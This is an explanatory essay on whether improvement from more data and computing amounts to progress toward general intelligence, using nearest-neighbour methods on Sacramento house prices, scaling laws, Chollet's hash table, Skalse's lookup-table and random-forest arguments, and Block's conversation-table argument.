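# Nearest-neighbour methods and whether scale alone is a step toward general intelligence

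## Lookup tables, nearest neighbours and neural networks

A nearest-neighbour method makes predictions from stored cases whose correct answers are known. When a new case comes in, the program finds the stored cases most like it and copies or averages their answers. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, find the idea in Alhazen's *Book of Optics*, an early eleventh-century work that explains visual recognition this way. They date the first formal statement to a 1951 technical report by the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges.

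A nearest-neighbour program usually gets better when it is given more cases, although only the length of its stored list changes. One argument concludes from this that high performance reached through more data and computing is not by itself progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but the term roughly means competence across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. The neural networks behind current AI systems also improve with more data and computing. They don't store an explicit list of cases, and much of the dispute is over what they store instead.

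### Exact lookup

The simplest way to answer from data is a lookup table, which stores input-output pairs and returns an output only when the exact input is in it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has an entry for 7 × 8 but not for 13 × 14, while someone who has learned to multiply can work out both.

Writers often use "lookup" more loosely than this. *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction*, for instance, describes the nearest-neighbour method as "relying on table lookup". That is a fair description of the storage, but the method also uses a measure of similarity, which a table lacks. A table of house sales holds a price for a house of exactly 2,049 square feet and none for one of 2,050. A nearest-neighbour method returns a price for both, and for any other house, because it can measure how similar each one is to the houses in the table.

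### The k-nearest-neighbour rule

A nearest-neighbour program trains by storing the examples. When a new case arrives, it measures the distance from that case to every stored case and takes the k closest, where k is a whole number chosen in advance. It then combines their answers, taking the most common one if they are categories and the average if they are numbers.

*Data Science*, an introductory textbook by Timbers, Campbell and Lee, uses the five sales below, from the area around Sacramento, California, to estimate the price of a 2,000-square-foot house. In this example, they are the only sales on record, and distance is the difference in floor area.

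| Size (sq ft) | City | Sale price (US dollars) | Distance from 2,000 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,049 | Roseville | 395,500 | 49 |
| 2,085 | Antelope | 408,431 | 85 |
| 1,876 | Sacramento | 299,940 | 124 |
| 1,829 | Roseville | 306,500 | 171 |
| 1,776 | Sacramento | 221,250 | 224 |

With k = 1, the program returns the price of the closest sale, $395,500. With k = 3, it averages the three closest sales and returns $367,957. With k = 5, it averages all five and returns $326,324.

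The best k depends on the data. A single neighbour may have sold for an unusual price, and averaging over more sales reduces the effect of such prices, but each extra neighbour is less like the house in question. If k equals the number of stored sales, every house gets the same predicted price.

Now take a mansion of 5,000 square feet, much larger than any house that has sold. The closest sale in size is the one in Antelope, which is 2,915 square feet smaller, so k = 1 gives $408,431. The three closest sales are the same three as before, so k = 3 gives $367,957, the same price as for the 2,000-square-foot house. With k = 3, a house of 50,000 square feet would get that price too. The rule doesn't keep raising the price as houses get larger than those already sold, and it calculates the price in the same way however far off the neighbours are. According to Chen and Shah, Alhazen's version did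 have an option to refuse when the new object was too different from all the known ones.

### What the distance carries

The designer chose to compare houses by floor area, which was not obviously a good choice. Suppose the 2,000-square-foot house is in the city of Sacramento, and the designer knows that location matters enough to count only sales in the same city. The nearest sale is now the 1,876-square-foot house, and with k = 1 the estimate falls from $395,500 to $299,940. The stored data haven't changed, so the entire $95,560 difference comes from what the designer knew or believed about houses.

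Units matter as well. If the designer adds the number of bedrooms without rescaling the figures, a difference of one bedroom counts as much as a difference of one square foot, which is almost nothing. Someone has to decide how much weight each feature gets. *Rule-based Machine Learning Methods for Functional Prediction* points out that the basic nearest-neighbour rule has no way to determine which features deserve more weight, and that its results are very sensitive to the distance measure. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features and distance "could make prediction impossible". Some procedures learn a distance from data, in some cases with neural networks, but then part of the learning happens in those procedures and not in the nearest-neighbour rule.

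Property appraisers work in much the same way, by hand. Fannie Mae's *Comparable Sales* (2025), a set of rules from the American company that buys home loans from lenders, requires at least three completed sales of similar properties, from the same market area where possible. If there are no truly comparable sales, the appraiser may use the best available but must explain why. Appraisers also adjust for differences, such as a change in market prices since an older sale. The plain k-nearest-neighbour rule makes no such adjustment. Adjusting a price requires some general idea of how a difference in date or location changes it, which no single row of the table contains.

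### Training data, test data and what counts as generalizing

Training data are the examples a learner learns from. Test data are examples the designer holds back until the end, to see how the learner does on cases it has not seen. The split is necessary because a learner can get a perfect score on its training data just by storing them. With k = 1 and no two sales tied, each stored sale is its own nearest neighbour, so the rule reproduces every recorded price.

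Timbers and colleagues show that this perfect score is a poor guide to accuracy on new data. They set aside a quarter of their 932 Sacramento house sales as test data. Within the rest, they repeatedly hide some sales and predict their prices from the others. Using one neighbour gives a typical error (root mean square) of about $107,000. The best setting they find, 52 neighbours, gives an error of about $84,600. On the test data, the error with 52 neighbours is about $90,500, which may be too large for someone buying a house.

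In technical use, generalization usually means accuracy on new cases drawn from the training distribution, which is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that the training examples came from. The 52-neighbour rule generalizes in this sense, since it prices unseen Sacramento houses better than one-neighbour copying does. But houses as large as the mansion are rare in the training distribution, so a test set drawn from it will contain few of them, and a learner can score well while pricing them very badly. Chen and Shah make the same point with data that follow a bell curve, where the stored examples lie mostly near the middle and a query far out in the tail gets neighbours that are not usefully close to it.

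Memorization means storing particular training examples in a form that helps only on those examples or close copies of them. Storing examples isn't necessarily memorization, because a nearest-neighbour method stores all of them and, with a sensible distance and k, still makes useful predictions about sales it never recorded.

The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, which is often far smaller than the number of measured values. A thousand photographs of one chair on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but only the angle changes, so the intrinsic dimension is one. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux note in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* that when data lie on a smooth surface of this kind, the dimension that matters for a nearest-neighbour classifier is that of the surface.

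### Kernel machines

The k-nearest-neighbour rule has a hard edge: the third neighbour counts fully and the fourth not at all. A kernel machine softens this. Its answer is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the stored examples:

f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

Here x is the new input, x₁ to xₙ are the training examples, and the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Training sets the weights α and sometimes the constant b. A common kernel is the Gaussian, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they get farther apart, at a rate that depends on a width the designer picks.

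Kernel regression, a closely related method, averages the stored answers, weighting each by its similarity to the new case. With a Gaussian kernel of width 100 square feet, it uses the five sales to price the 2,000-square-foot house at about $366,000, giving the closest sale roughly eleven times the weight of the farthest. As before, the designer contributes knowledge, here by choosing the kernel. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes that in most applications people choose the kernel by hand beforehand.

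Kernel machines may link nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) argues for the claim in its title. How much that result shows about lookup is disputed, and depends on what kind of kernel training produces.

### Neural networks

The designer of a neural network writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and uses the examples to set them. The network then answers using the formula, without keeping the examples.

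The smallest version of this is a straight line, which has two parameters. The least-squares fit to the five sales is roughly price = 542.5 × size − 717,000. Once those two numbers are fixed, the designer can discard the sales data. For the 2,000-square-foot house, the line gives about $368,000, within a few hundred dollars of the three-neighbour answer. For the mansion, it gives about $2 million, compared with $367,957 from the three-neighbour method. The two methods nearly agree in the middle of the data but differ by a factor of about five outside it. The line is also unreliable outside the data, since it prices a 1,000-square-foot house at minus $174,000. A learned rule can extrapolate beyond the stored cases, but its predictions there are accurate only if the rule still holds.

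A neural network has the same character with a far more flexible formula. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the incoming numbers using its own parameters and then bends the result with a simple non-linear function. The usual way to set the parameters is gradient descent. The training program measures the error on some examples with a quantity called the loss, works out for each parameter which direction of change would reduce the loss, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write one step as

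θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L for the slope of the loss and η for the size of the step.

A nearest-neighbour method needs its training examples every time it runs, as the tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (2020) stresses. A trained neural network runs on its parameters alone, but it can still memorize its training data. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and Lavie and colleagues describe how such a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new data. The parameters may therefore contain a copy of the examples, a general rule, or some of each.

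Networks also differ in where their measure of similarity comes from. Lavie and colleagues describe one regime in which the network's internal description of the inputs barely changes during training, and the network behaves like a kernel machine whose kernel was fixed at the start. In the other regime, called feature learning, training changes the internal description and therefore which inputs count as similar. They report that practical networks often operate far from the first regime. A house-pricing network could therefore learn during training that location matters, whereas a person had to build this into the distance used by the nearest-neighbour rule.

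### Language models and scale

A language model is a system, today almost always a neural network, that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the training text supplies the correct next tokens, and gradient descent adjusts the model to raise their probabilities. Developers usually train the models behind chat assistants further after this stage.

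In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) divide next-word prediction into two steps. The model first turns the preceding text into a fixed-length list of numbers, then predicts the next word from that list. They observe that any English speaker knows "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" call for the same continuations, even without knowing what Dickens wrote. Recognizing this similarity is a separate skill from supplying a book title, which is the sort of fact a system could keep in an explicit store or implicitly in its parameters. Their own model had 247 million parameters and a training text of 103 million tokens, so it had plenty of parameters in which to store such facts.

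Scale, in what follows, means the quantity of training data, parameters and computation, with the method held fixed. A scaling law is a measured formula for how error falls as scale grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of data, parameters or computation, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches however large C becomes, and A and α are positive constants fitted to measurements. In many language-model experiments the exponent α is small, so large multiples of computing buy modest reductions in loss. With α = 0.05, to take an illustrative figure, ten times the computing removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about a million times as much.

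These formulas have been useful for planning, but they are not laws like those of physics. Lavie and colleagues caution that the exponent can depend on how people prepare the data and whether the network learns features, and that even the shape of the formula may partly reflect how researchers fit it. The curves also show only how fast the loss falls on data like the training data, not how the system reduces it, and nearest-neighbour methods have falling error curves too.

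If a system steadily improves because it has more stored cases to match against, is that a step toward general intelligence or only a bigger store? Do today's neural networks improve in that way, or do they learn rules that hold far from anything in their training data?

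## The argument that skill bought with data is not general intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the fullest case for the well-known view that a system that improves only by storing more cases gets no closer to general intelligence, however well it performs. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought that the field was measuring skill at particular tasks when its goal was the ability to handle new ones, and that enough data can produce the skill without the ability.

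### Chollet's hash table

Programmers often build lookup tables as hash tables, in which a formula called the hash function turns each input into the number of a storage slot. The program can then go straight to that slot instead of searching the whole table. An ordinary hash function scatters similar inputs across unrelated slots, but Chollet's example uses a locality-sensitive one, which tends to send similar inputs to the same slot. For a new input, the program finds the slot and returns the answer stored there for earlier inputs, so the table behaves like a nearest-neighbour method.

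A crude hash function for the five Sacramento sales would drop the last two digits of the floor area. The houses of 2,049 and 2,085 square feet both go to slot 20, those of 1,876 and 1,829 to slot 18, and the one of 1,776 to slot 17. A new house of 2,000 square feet also goes to slot 20, and the program returns the average price in that slot, about $402,000. A house of 1,999 square feet goes to slot 19 and gets no answer, though it is one square foot smaller. Practical systems reduce this problem by using several hash functions at once.

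Each slot covers a range of 100 square feet, however many sales the table holds. More sales fill more slots and make the averages steadier, but each sale affects only the estimates for houses in its own slot. The program can price the 5,000-square-foot mansion only if the table includes a sale of between 5,000 and 5,099 square feet, no matter how many smaller houses it includes. In Chollet's terms, the table generalizes locally, and the hash function alone determines how far.

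Such a table can still become very good at a task. Chollet's recipe is to sample the possible situations densely and attach a suitable action to each one. Video games suit this because the game can generate situations without end. If three quantities describe every situation in a simple game, and cutting each quantity into 100 steps is fine enough, the table needs 100 × 100 × 100 slots, or a million. Once someone has found a good action for every slot, the table gives a good action in any situation the game can produce. But if the game's makers swap the functions of two buttons, every entry that uses those buttons becomes wrong and has to be corrected separately, whereas a person would work out the change after a few presses.

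If a table's slots have a fixed width, that width limits how much more data can improve it. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a losing one, so a hash function that groups many positions together will group some that need different moves, and more data won't separate them. The designer can make the slots narrower, which requires more data to fill them, or have the program always use the closest stored case, which gets closer as cases accumulate. Either way, the designer chooses the measure of similarity, and the data never improve it.

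### Levels of generalization

Chollet informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that hold no uncertainty for the program or its maker | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every position |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new pictures |
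| Broad ("flexibility") | A wide category of related tasks, including situations the makers could not foresee | A fully self-driving car; a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

Local generalization is close to the technical meaning of "generalization", which is accuracy on new cases from the training distribution. The hash table generalizes locally, and more data makes it more accurate without raising it to a higher level of generalization. Chollet reserves the term "general intelligence" for extreme generalization, and is mainly interested in extreme generalization across the tasks people face. He wrote in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalization.

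Chollet also distinguishes between situations that are new only to the program and those that are new to its developer as well. System-centric generalization covers both kinds, while developer-aware generalization covers only the second. Suppose the designer of the house-price program has it compare only houses in the same city, and its estimates for unseen houses improve. Under the system-centric measure, the whole improvement is credited to the program. The developer-aware measure adjusts for the designer's prior knowledge that location matters.

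### Two ways to buy skill

One way to give a program skill is to build in unlimited prior knowledge. An engineer can write a chatbot by typing in an answer to every expected question, or solve an IQ-test puzzle and write the solution as a program. In Chollet's view, the intelligence in these cases belongs to the engineer and not to the program.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the best-known example. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People do use these abilities when they play, but Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves. Chollet argues that neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything except similar board games.

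The other way to raise a system's skill is to give it unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because anyone who plays well must have learned the game and could presumably have learned many other things in the same way. A machine may have reached the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much built-in knowledge the system started with and how much experience it had, so Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns these into new skills.

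The hash table proves that skill can keep rising without any gain in generality, but not that this always happens. Chollet makes the broader claim that solving a task with unlimited data "does not bring us any closer to broad AI or general AI". This is true of the hash table by construction, because the data never change the hash function. In a neural network, feature learning can change the measure of similarity, so whether the claim holds depends on how useful those changes are outside the training data.

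Chollet claimed that the neural networks of 2019 were much like locality-sensitive hash tables. Part of his evidence was that 30 million training situations had not been enough to teach a network to drive. This shows that such networks needed a lot of data, but not that they worked by storing cases. He also accepted that later methods might generalize more strongly, but thought that high skill alone could never show that they did.

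### The usual case for scaling

Chollet mainly targeted programs built for single games. Language models train on text about almost everything, and people expect general intelligence from them for a different reason. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s looked for progress in new architectures, or ways of arranging a network. Leading figures such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei credit the scaling laws with the turn to ever larger systems.

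Skalse (2023), in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, reconstructs the reasoning that leads from steady improvement to AGI. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in computer science from Oxford, wrote this forum post to collect the sceptics' arguments, and did not mean it as a balanced view. In Skalse's numbering, the premises are roughly these:

1. Next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that solved it could solve every other AI problem too.
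2. Language models get smoothly better at next-word prediction as parameters, training time and data grow, and the limit they approach is at least human performance.
3. A model that reached its limit would have developed internal circuits for all or most of the tasks of intelligent behaviour.
4. The limit is high enough for AI-complete performance.

The simplest version of the argument uses only premises 1 and 2. Skalse points out that human-level prediction can't be enough, because even GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, predicted the next word more accurately than people do. A defender therefore has to add premise 3 or premise 4. If premise 4 is true, the right prompt would in theory be enough to make the finished model behave intelligently. If only premise 3 is true, the model would contain the necessary parts, but someone would have to extract them.

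Skalse then describes a learner that saves all of its training text in a lookup table. For a passage that is in the table, it predicts the word that most often came next, or picks a word at random according to how often each one did. For any other passage, it treats all words as equally likely. Given a fixed distribution of text, and enough data and storage, this table eventually predicts as well as anything can. (It needs one small repair. It has to keep back a little probability for continuations it hasn't recorded, because the usual loss is infinite when something with probability zero happens.)

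So the table satisfies premise 2, and if premises 1 and 4 are also true, it provides AGI to anyone who can pay for it. Skalse considers it clear that nobody could build AGI this way in the real world. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a similar table for holding conversations, to make a different point about intelligence.

The premises describe eventual performance but not the data and computing needed to reach it. Skalse says that to repair the argument, its defenders must add the premise that language models reach the required level with a practical amount of both.

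### How the four premises hold up

Premise 1 is about the task, not any method, so the lookup table doesn't count against it. Skalse argues for it on the grounds that human-level question answering seems to be AI-complete and that answering a question is a case of predicting the next words. One commenter doubted that language covers so much, giving the example of describing a human face to a system without visual processing. Skalse replied that one could describe the picture as a grid of flat colours, but did not hold the premise strongly.

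Premise 2 says that performance improves smoothly, which may sound like a sign that the system is learning something general. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) analyses a learner that only memorizes. Suppose each input i has one correct answer and turns up with probability θᵢ. After n training examples, the learner fails on the next input only if that input is new to it, so the expected error is

E(n) = Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

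Each term shrinks as n grows, and the sum tends to zero. The rate depends on how common the different inputs are. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. If θᵢ is proportional to 1/i^(α+1), where i is the input's rank from most to least common, then after n examples the learner has probably seen most inputs up to a rank of about n^(1/(α+1)). Rarer inputs account for most of the remaining error, which falls in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, a case that *Learning Curve Theory* simulates, the error is about 0.69/√n, which is 7% after 100 examples and 0.7% after 10,000.

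This is a power law, the same form as the scaling laws for language models. *Learning Curve Theory* also fits one to a word-classification task on the first 20,469 words of a real book, where the curve follows the power law until the rarest words make it deviate. A smooth scaling curve is therefore compatible with pure memorization.

The power-law curves of real networks may not come from memorization. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) notes that kernel regression can produce such curves too, for a different reason, so we can't tell from the shape of a curve how the system learned. Single words also recur far more often than long passages, so a table of whole passages would improve much more slowly than a table of words.

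The lookup table does not affect premise 3, because the premise is about what language models contain and the table is not a language model. Skalse argues separately against the premise, on the grounds that language models learn to write text that would be unsurprising on the internet, and that predicting the exact words of research papers is a different task from doing research.

A second commenter replied that text on the internet includes people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments, so the simplest program that predicts such text would plausibly do these things too. Skalse answered that training almost certainly doesn't find the simplest program, and that it may find a huge collection of simple rules of thumb that together produce convincing text. Many people once wrongly thought that human-level chess would require human-like strategy.

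Skalse also cited work on text with scrambled word order as some evidence for the rules-of-thumb picture. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because a good score on scrambled text may still require arithmetic. To fill in the number missing from the scrambled sum "= 32 44 +", for example, a model does best by guessing some combination of 76, 12 and −12, which requires adding and subtracting.

Premise 4 is harder to assess than it looks. The limit is perfect prediction of what people write, including their mistakes. If asked about an unsolved problem, a perfect predictor of existing text would produce what people usually write about it, which is not a solution. Getting close to the limit may not be enough either, because the loss is an average over all words. Suppose one word in a million belongs to a step in a difficult proof, and a model's loss on those words is 10 units higher than it need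 be. The average loss is then only 0.00001 higher, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

### The random forest

Skalse calls the lookup table "somewhat silly" and offers a more realistic example in the comments. A decision tree sorts an input with a series of questions, such as whether a house is larger than 1,900 square feet, and returns the typical answer for the training examples sorted into the same group. A random forest combines many such trees, each built with some randomness so that they differ.

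Skalse guesses that the output of an enormous random forest trained on the same text as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be worse than GPT-3's but still very impressive, and that it would keep improving with more data. But Skalse thinks few people would expect a big enough forest to become an AGI, and that viewing language models the same way makes long timelines to AGI seem plausible.

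The second commenter did not share this intuition and found it "pretty plausible" that a big enough forest could lead to AGI, for the same reasons that a neural network could. The commenter thought this was less likely than with networks because nobody had seen the scaling laws of forests extend as far and because forests are somewhat less like brains. The commenter agreed that forests probably generalize worse, since otherwise people would have noticed and used them instead of networks. But that reason comes from experience with forests and doesn't apply to networks.

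The claim that forests keep improving also needs qualification, because *Models under which random forests perform badly; consequences for applications* (2019) describes kinds of data on which the standard random forest approaches the best possible predictor extremely slowly, or may never reach it. The evidence is mostly intuitive argument and numerical experiments, but it still makes the lookup table the safer counterexample, because the table's convergence follows from simple probability.

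When the commenter asked why a forest should fail, Skalse did not rule out success, but doubted that a forest could learn representations that work well on cases unlike its training data. Two learners may approach the same limit but differ in how much data they need and how they handle unfamiliar cases. Skalse considers these differences at least as important as the limit.

Skalse's own examples show how much a method's performance with unlimited data can differ from its performance in practice. Skalse writes that decision trees reach 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and that there is no way to get them to 99%. The same post then lists decision trees among the methods that eventually reach any level of performance. Both statements can be true, because CIFAR-10 has a fixed number of photographs and "eventually" assumes an unlimited supply.

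### Objections that would count against people

More broadly, the second commenter complained that most of Skalse's direct arguments against scaling would also show that humans aren't generally intelligent. Skalse had observed that GPT-3 could play chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words, and took this as a sign that it had memorized a lot of chess. The commenter replied that a person can play chess but can't fold a protein, even after hearing the rules, and that people navigate three dimensions using rules of thumb that would work badly in ten. Skalse had also objected that networks lose old knowledge when they train on new data, and the commenter pointed out that people often forget things too.

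Skalse's main answer was that a brain, unlike a network, is not a blank system trained by gradient descent, so it may have abilities that a network lacks. That may well be true, but the commenter's argument is stronger. Skalse's argument yields a false conclusion when applied to people, so it needs another premise stating which difference between brains and networks matters, and why. The maze example is also dated, since it concerns one model from 2020.

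This complaint applies less to Chollet's position, because he accepts that human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest procedures, going to the farthest point each time. He concludes that general intelligence is a matter of degree, within some range of tasks.

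The complaint doesn't apply to the lookup-table argument, which doesn't depend on networks lacking anything. The argument is only against inferring intelligence from performance, and that inference can fail with people too. In another of Skalse's examples, a child gets a decent score on an arithmetic test without learning to multiply, by memorizing special cases, such as that 11 times a single digit is the digit written twice.

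### Three conclusions of rising strength

The most modest conclusion is that skill at one task doesn't show generality, and the hash table and Deep Blue are enough to establish this. Chollet extends the point to fixed collections of tasks, because developers who know the tasks in advance can build in knowledge or train for each one. Such preparation becomes a less plausible explanation for good performance as the tasks get more varied and less predictable, since nobody can prepare for all of them.

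A stronger conclusion is that success with unlimited data shows nothing about what a feasible amount of data would achieve. Skalse's lookup table also establishes this. Skalse compares the opposite reasoning to planning to reach the moon by ladder, on the grounds that a ladder's height grows in proportion to its material and so a large enough one should get there. Measured scaling curves are better evidence than results for unlimited data, because they show the rate of improvement at feasible scales. But they show it for loss on text, and researchers still have to connect that to abilities.

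In January 2023, Skalse thought it was unclear whether language models would get far enough in practice, and noted that developers were already close to using all the text in existence. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) treated the same uncertainty as decisive for forecasts. If scaling kept working, Patel saw reason to expect AI that could automate most cognitive labour by 2040 or much sooner. If it didn't, the path to AGI seemed much longer.

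Neither the hash table nor the lookup table supports the strongest conclusion, that scaling cannot produce AGI. Skalse says that none of the post's arguments strongly refutes the scaling view. What the conclusion would rule out depends on what counts as scaling. One commenter noted that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT came from well-chosen training data rather than greater size. Skalse considered such changes minor additions and counted them as part of the scaling view. If scaling means adding data and computing power while keeping the method fixed, the conclusion would leave open whether developers could produce AGI by also changing the method.

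Another forum post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, does draw the strong conclusion, by adding the premise that "General intelligence means learning fast." Its example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. The post argues that a human who played AlphaStar a hundred times in a month would learn how it plays and exploit its weaknesses. AlphaStar does not keep learning as it plays, and even if it did, it would learn more than 2,500 times more slowly than a person.

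The premise is reasonable and close to Chollet's own view of intelligence. But one game-playing program isn't enough to establish that larger systems will learn new things just as slowly. That would require showing that neural networks share the hash table's central limitation, which is that no amount of data improves its measure of similarity.

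## A lookup table that can hold a conversation

Decades before Skalse, the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), that a machine could respond to everything just as an intelligent person would and still have no intelligence. Intelligence here means being able to think or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

### The definition Block set out to refute

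*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. In the usual version, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

Block objects that this makes intelligence depend on the judge, who might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist using a list of keywords and stock replies, so a mention of a father might produce "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The program was about 200 lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy to talk with it.

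So Block builds a better definition for the behaviourists, who hold that having a mind means behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can say what makes a reply sensible without relying on a judge's opinion. He defines intelligence as a capacity rather than a tendency, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or may prefer to act stupid. He calls this the neo-Turing Test conception, and it identifies conversational intelligence with the capacity to give sensible replies to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be".

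Block designed his machine to fake intelligence perfectly, in every possible conversation, without being intelligent. It is hard to see how anything could do this, which makes a behaviourist definition of intelligence harder to refute than most. A behaviourist definition of pain, for example, fails because people can hide real pain and act out pain they don't feel.

### The string-searching machine

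Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because there are finitely many words and a limit to how fast anyone types. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team that lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible throughout. To make the replies convincing, the team gives that party a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha. The machine stores the list on tape and works like this:

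1. The judge types a sentence, say "What did you pay for your house?"
2. The machine finds every conversation on the list that opens with that exact sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge types another sentence.
4. The machine finds every conversation that opens with exactly those three sentences, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

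Many conversations on the list share their opening sentences, and the tape repeats those sentences every time. Block's second design, the tree-searching machine, avoids the repetition. The team writes one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could come next, and so on, so that every conversation is a path through a tree. If the judge had only three possible remarks at each turn, the team would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 replies to cover four turns. The program just follows the branch that matches what the judge has typed.

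Either machine can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types, so it is intelligent under the definition. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He concludes that the definition is false, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. He calls this view psychologism.

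The idea was not entirely new. John McCarthy mentioned the table in passing in 1956, according to the computer scientist Drew McDermott in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). That year, McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a definition of thinking must include "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

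Unlike Chollet's hash table, Block's machine has no measure of similarity and never generalizes. It doesn't need to, because the team has already written a reply to everything the judge could type.

Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. An intelligent creature could have eyes that record only a grid of black and white dots, so it could see only a finite number of things in a given time. A large enough table could then control a robot in every situation it might meet.

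### Echoes and elementary processing

Block argues that the string-searching machine's intelligence is really its programmers', because a programmer thought of each of its puns. He doesn't think the same is true of every intelligent machine just because people built it. If designers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents.

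Another complaint is that Block is quietly changing the meaning of "intelligent", a word people normally apply on the basis of what someone does. He replies with a story about Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black in one game and white in the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's opening move, plays it against the second, takes the second's answer back to the first board, and so on. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, so Jones is certain to get either two draws or a win and a loss. Anyone who learned of this method would stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's talent, and could do so without changing what "intelligent" means.

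Jones's moves echo the grandmasters' intelligence, and the machine's replies echo the programmers'. But Block adds in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because it echoes anyone. The same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers.

That may seem chauvinistic, as if machines had to process information the way people do. Block agrees that it would be wrong to require this. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be crude to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently from ours. He rules out only one kind of processing, which he says lacks the necessary "richness". He doesn't define richness, except to say that it may have to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

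He doesn't need to say more to refute a definition. A definition of life that included paper clips would be wrong even if nobody had a better one. But without an account of richness, the argument is little help in judging cases between a table and a mind, such as a nearest-neighbour method with a well-chosen distance, or a random forest.

### How large the table would be

Block mentions Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words, as a way to keep the table small. Suppose the judge uses only these words and every remark is ten words long. There are then 850¹⁰ possible first remarks, or about 2 × 10²⁹, and 850³⁰ possible sequences of three remarks, or about 8 × 10⁸⁷. A common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸⁰, so the tree-searching machine would already need more replies than that.

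Most of these remarks are gibberish. The definition requires a sensible reply even to gibberish. But suppose the judge agrees to make only sensible remarks, and that this leaves only ten possible words at each point.

| Ten-word remarks by the judge | Sequences with any of 850 words | Sequences with ten possible words at each point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 8 × 10⁸⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| 8 | 2 × 10²³⁴ | 10⁸⁰ |
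| 50 | 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁴ | 10⁵⁰⁰ |

Even with this cooperative judge, the number of replies reaches the number of atoms at the eighth remark, and an hour allows many more remarks. Block estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities each, a number he admits is arbitrary. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, using 10,000 common words and a few invented ones, and estimates 3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn.

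Block suggests some ways to save space. The machine only has to do as well as a real person, and real people misread things, get bored and ramble. So a fairly small set of trees combined with some ELIZA-style tricks might be enough.

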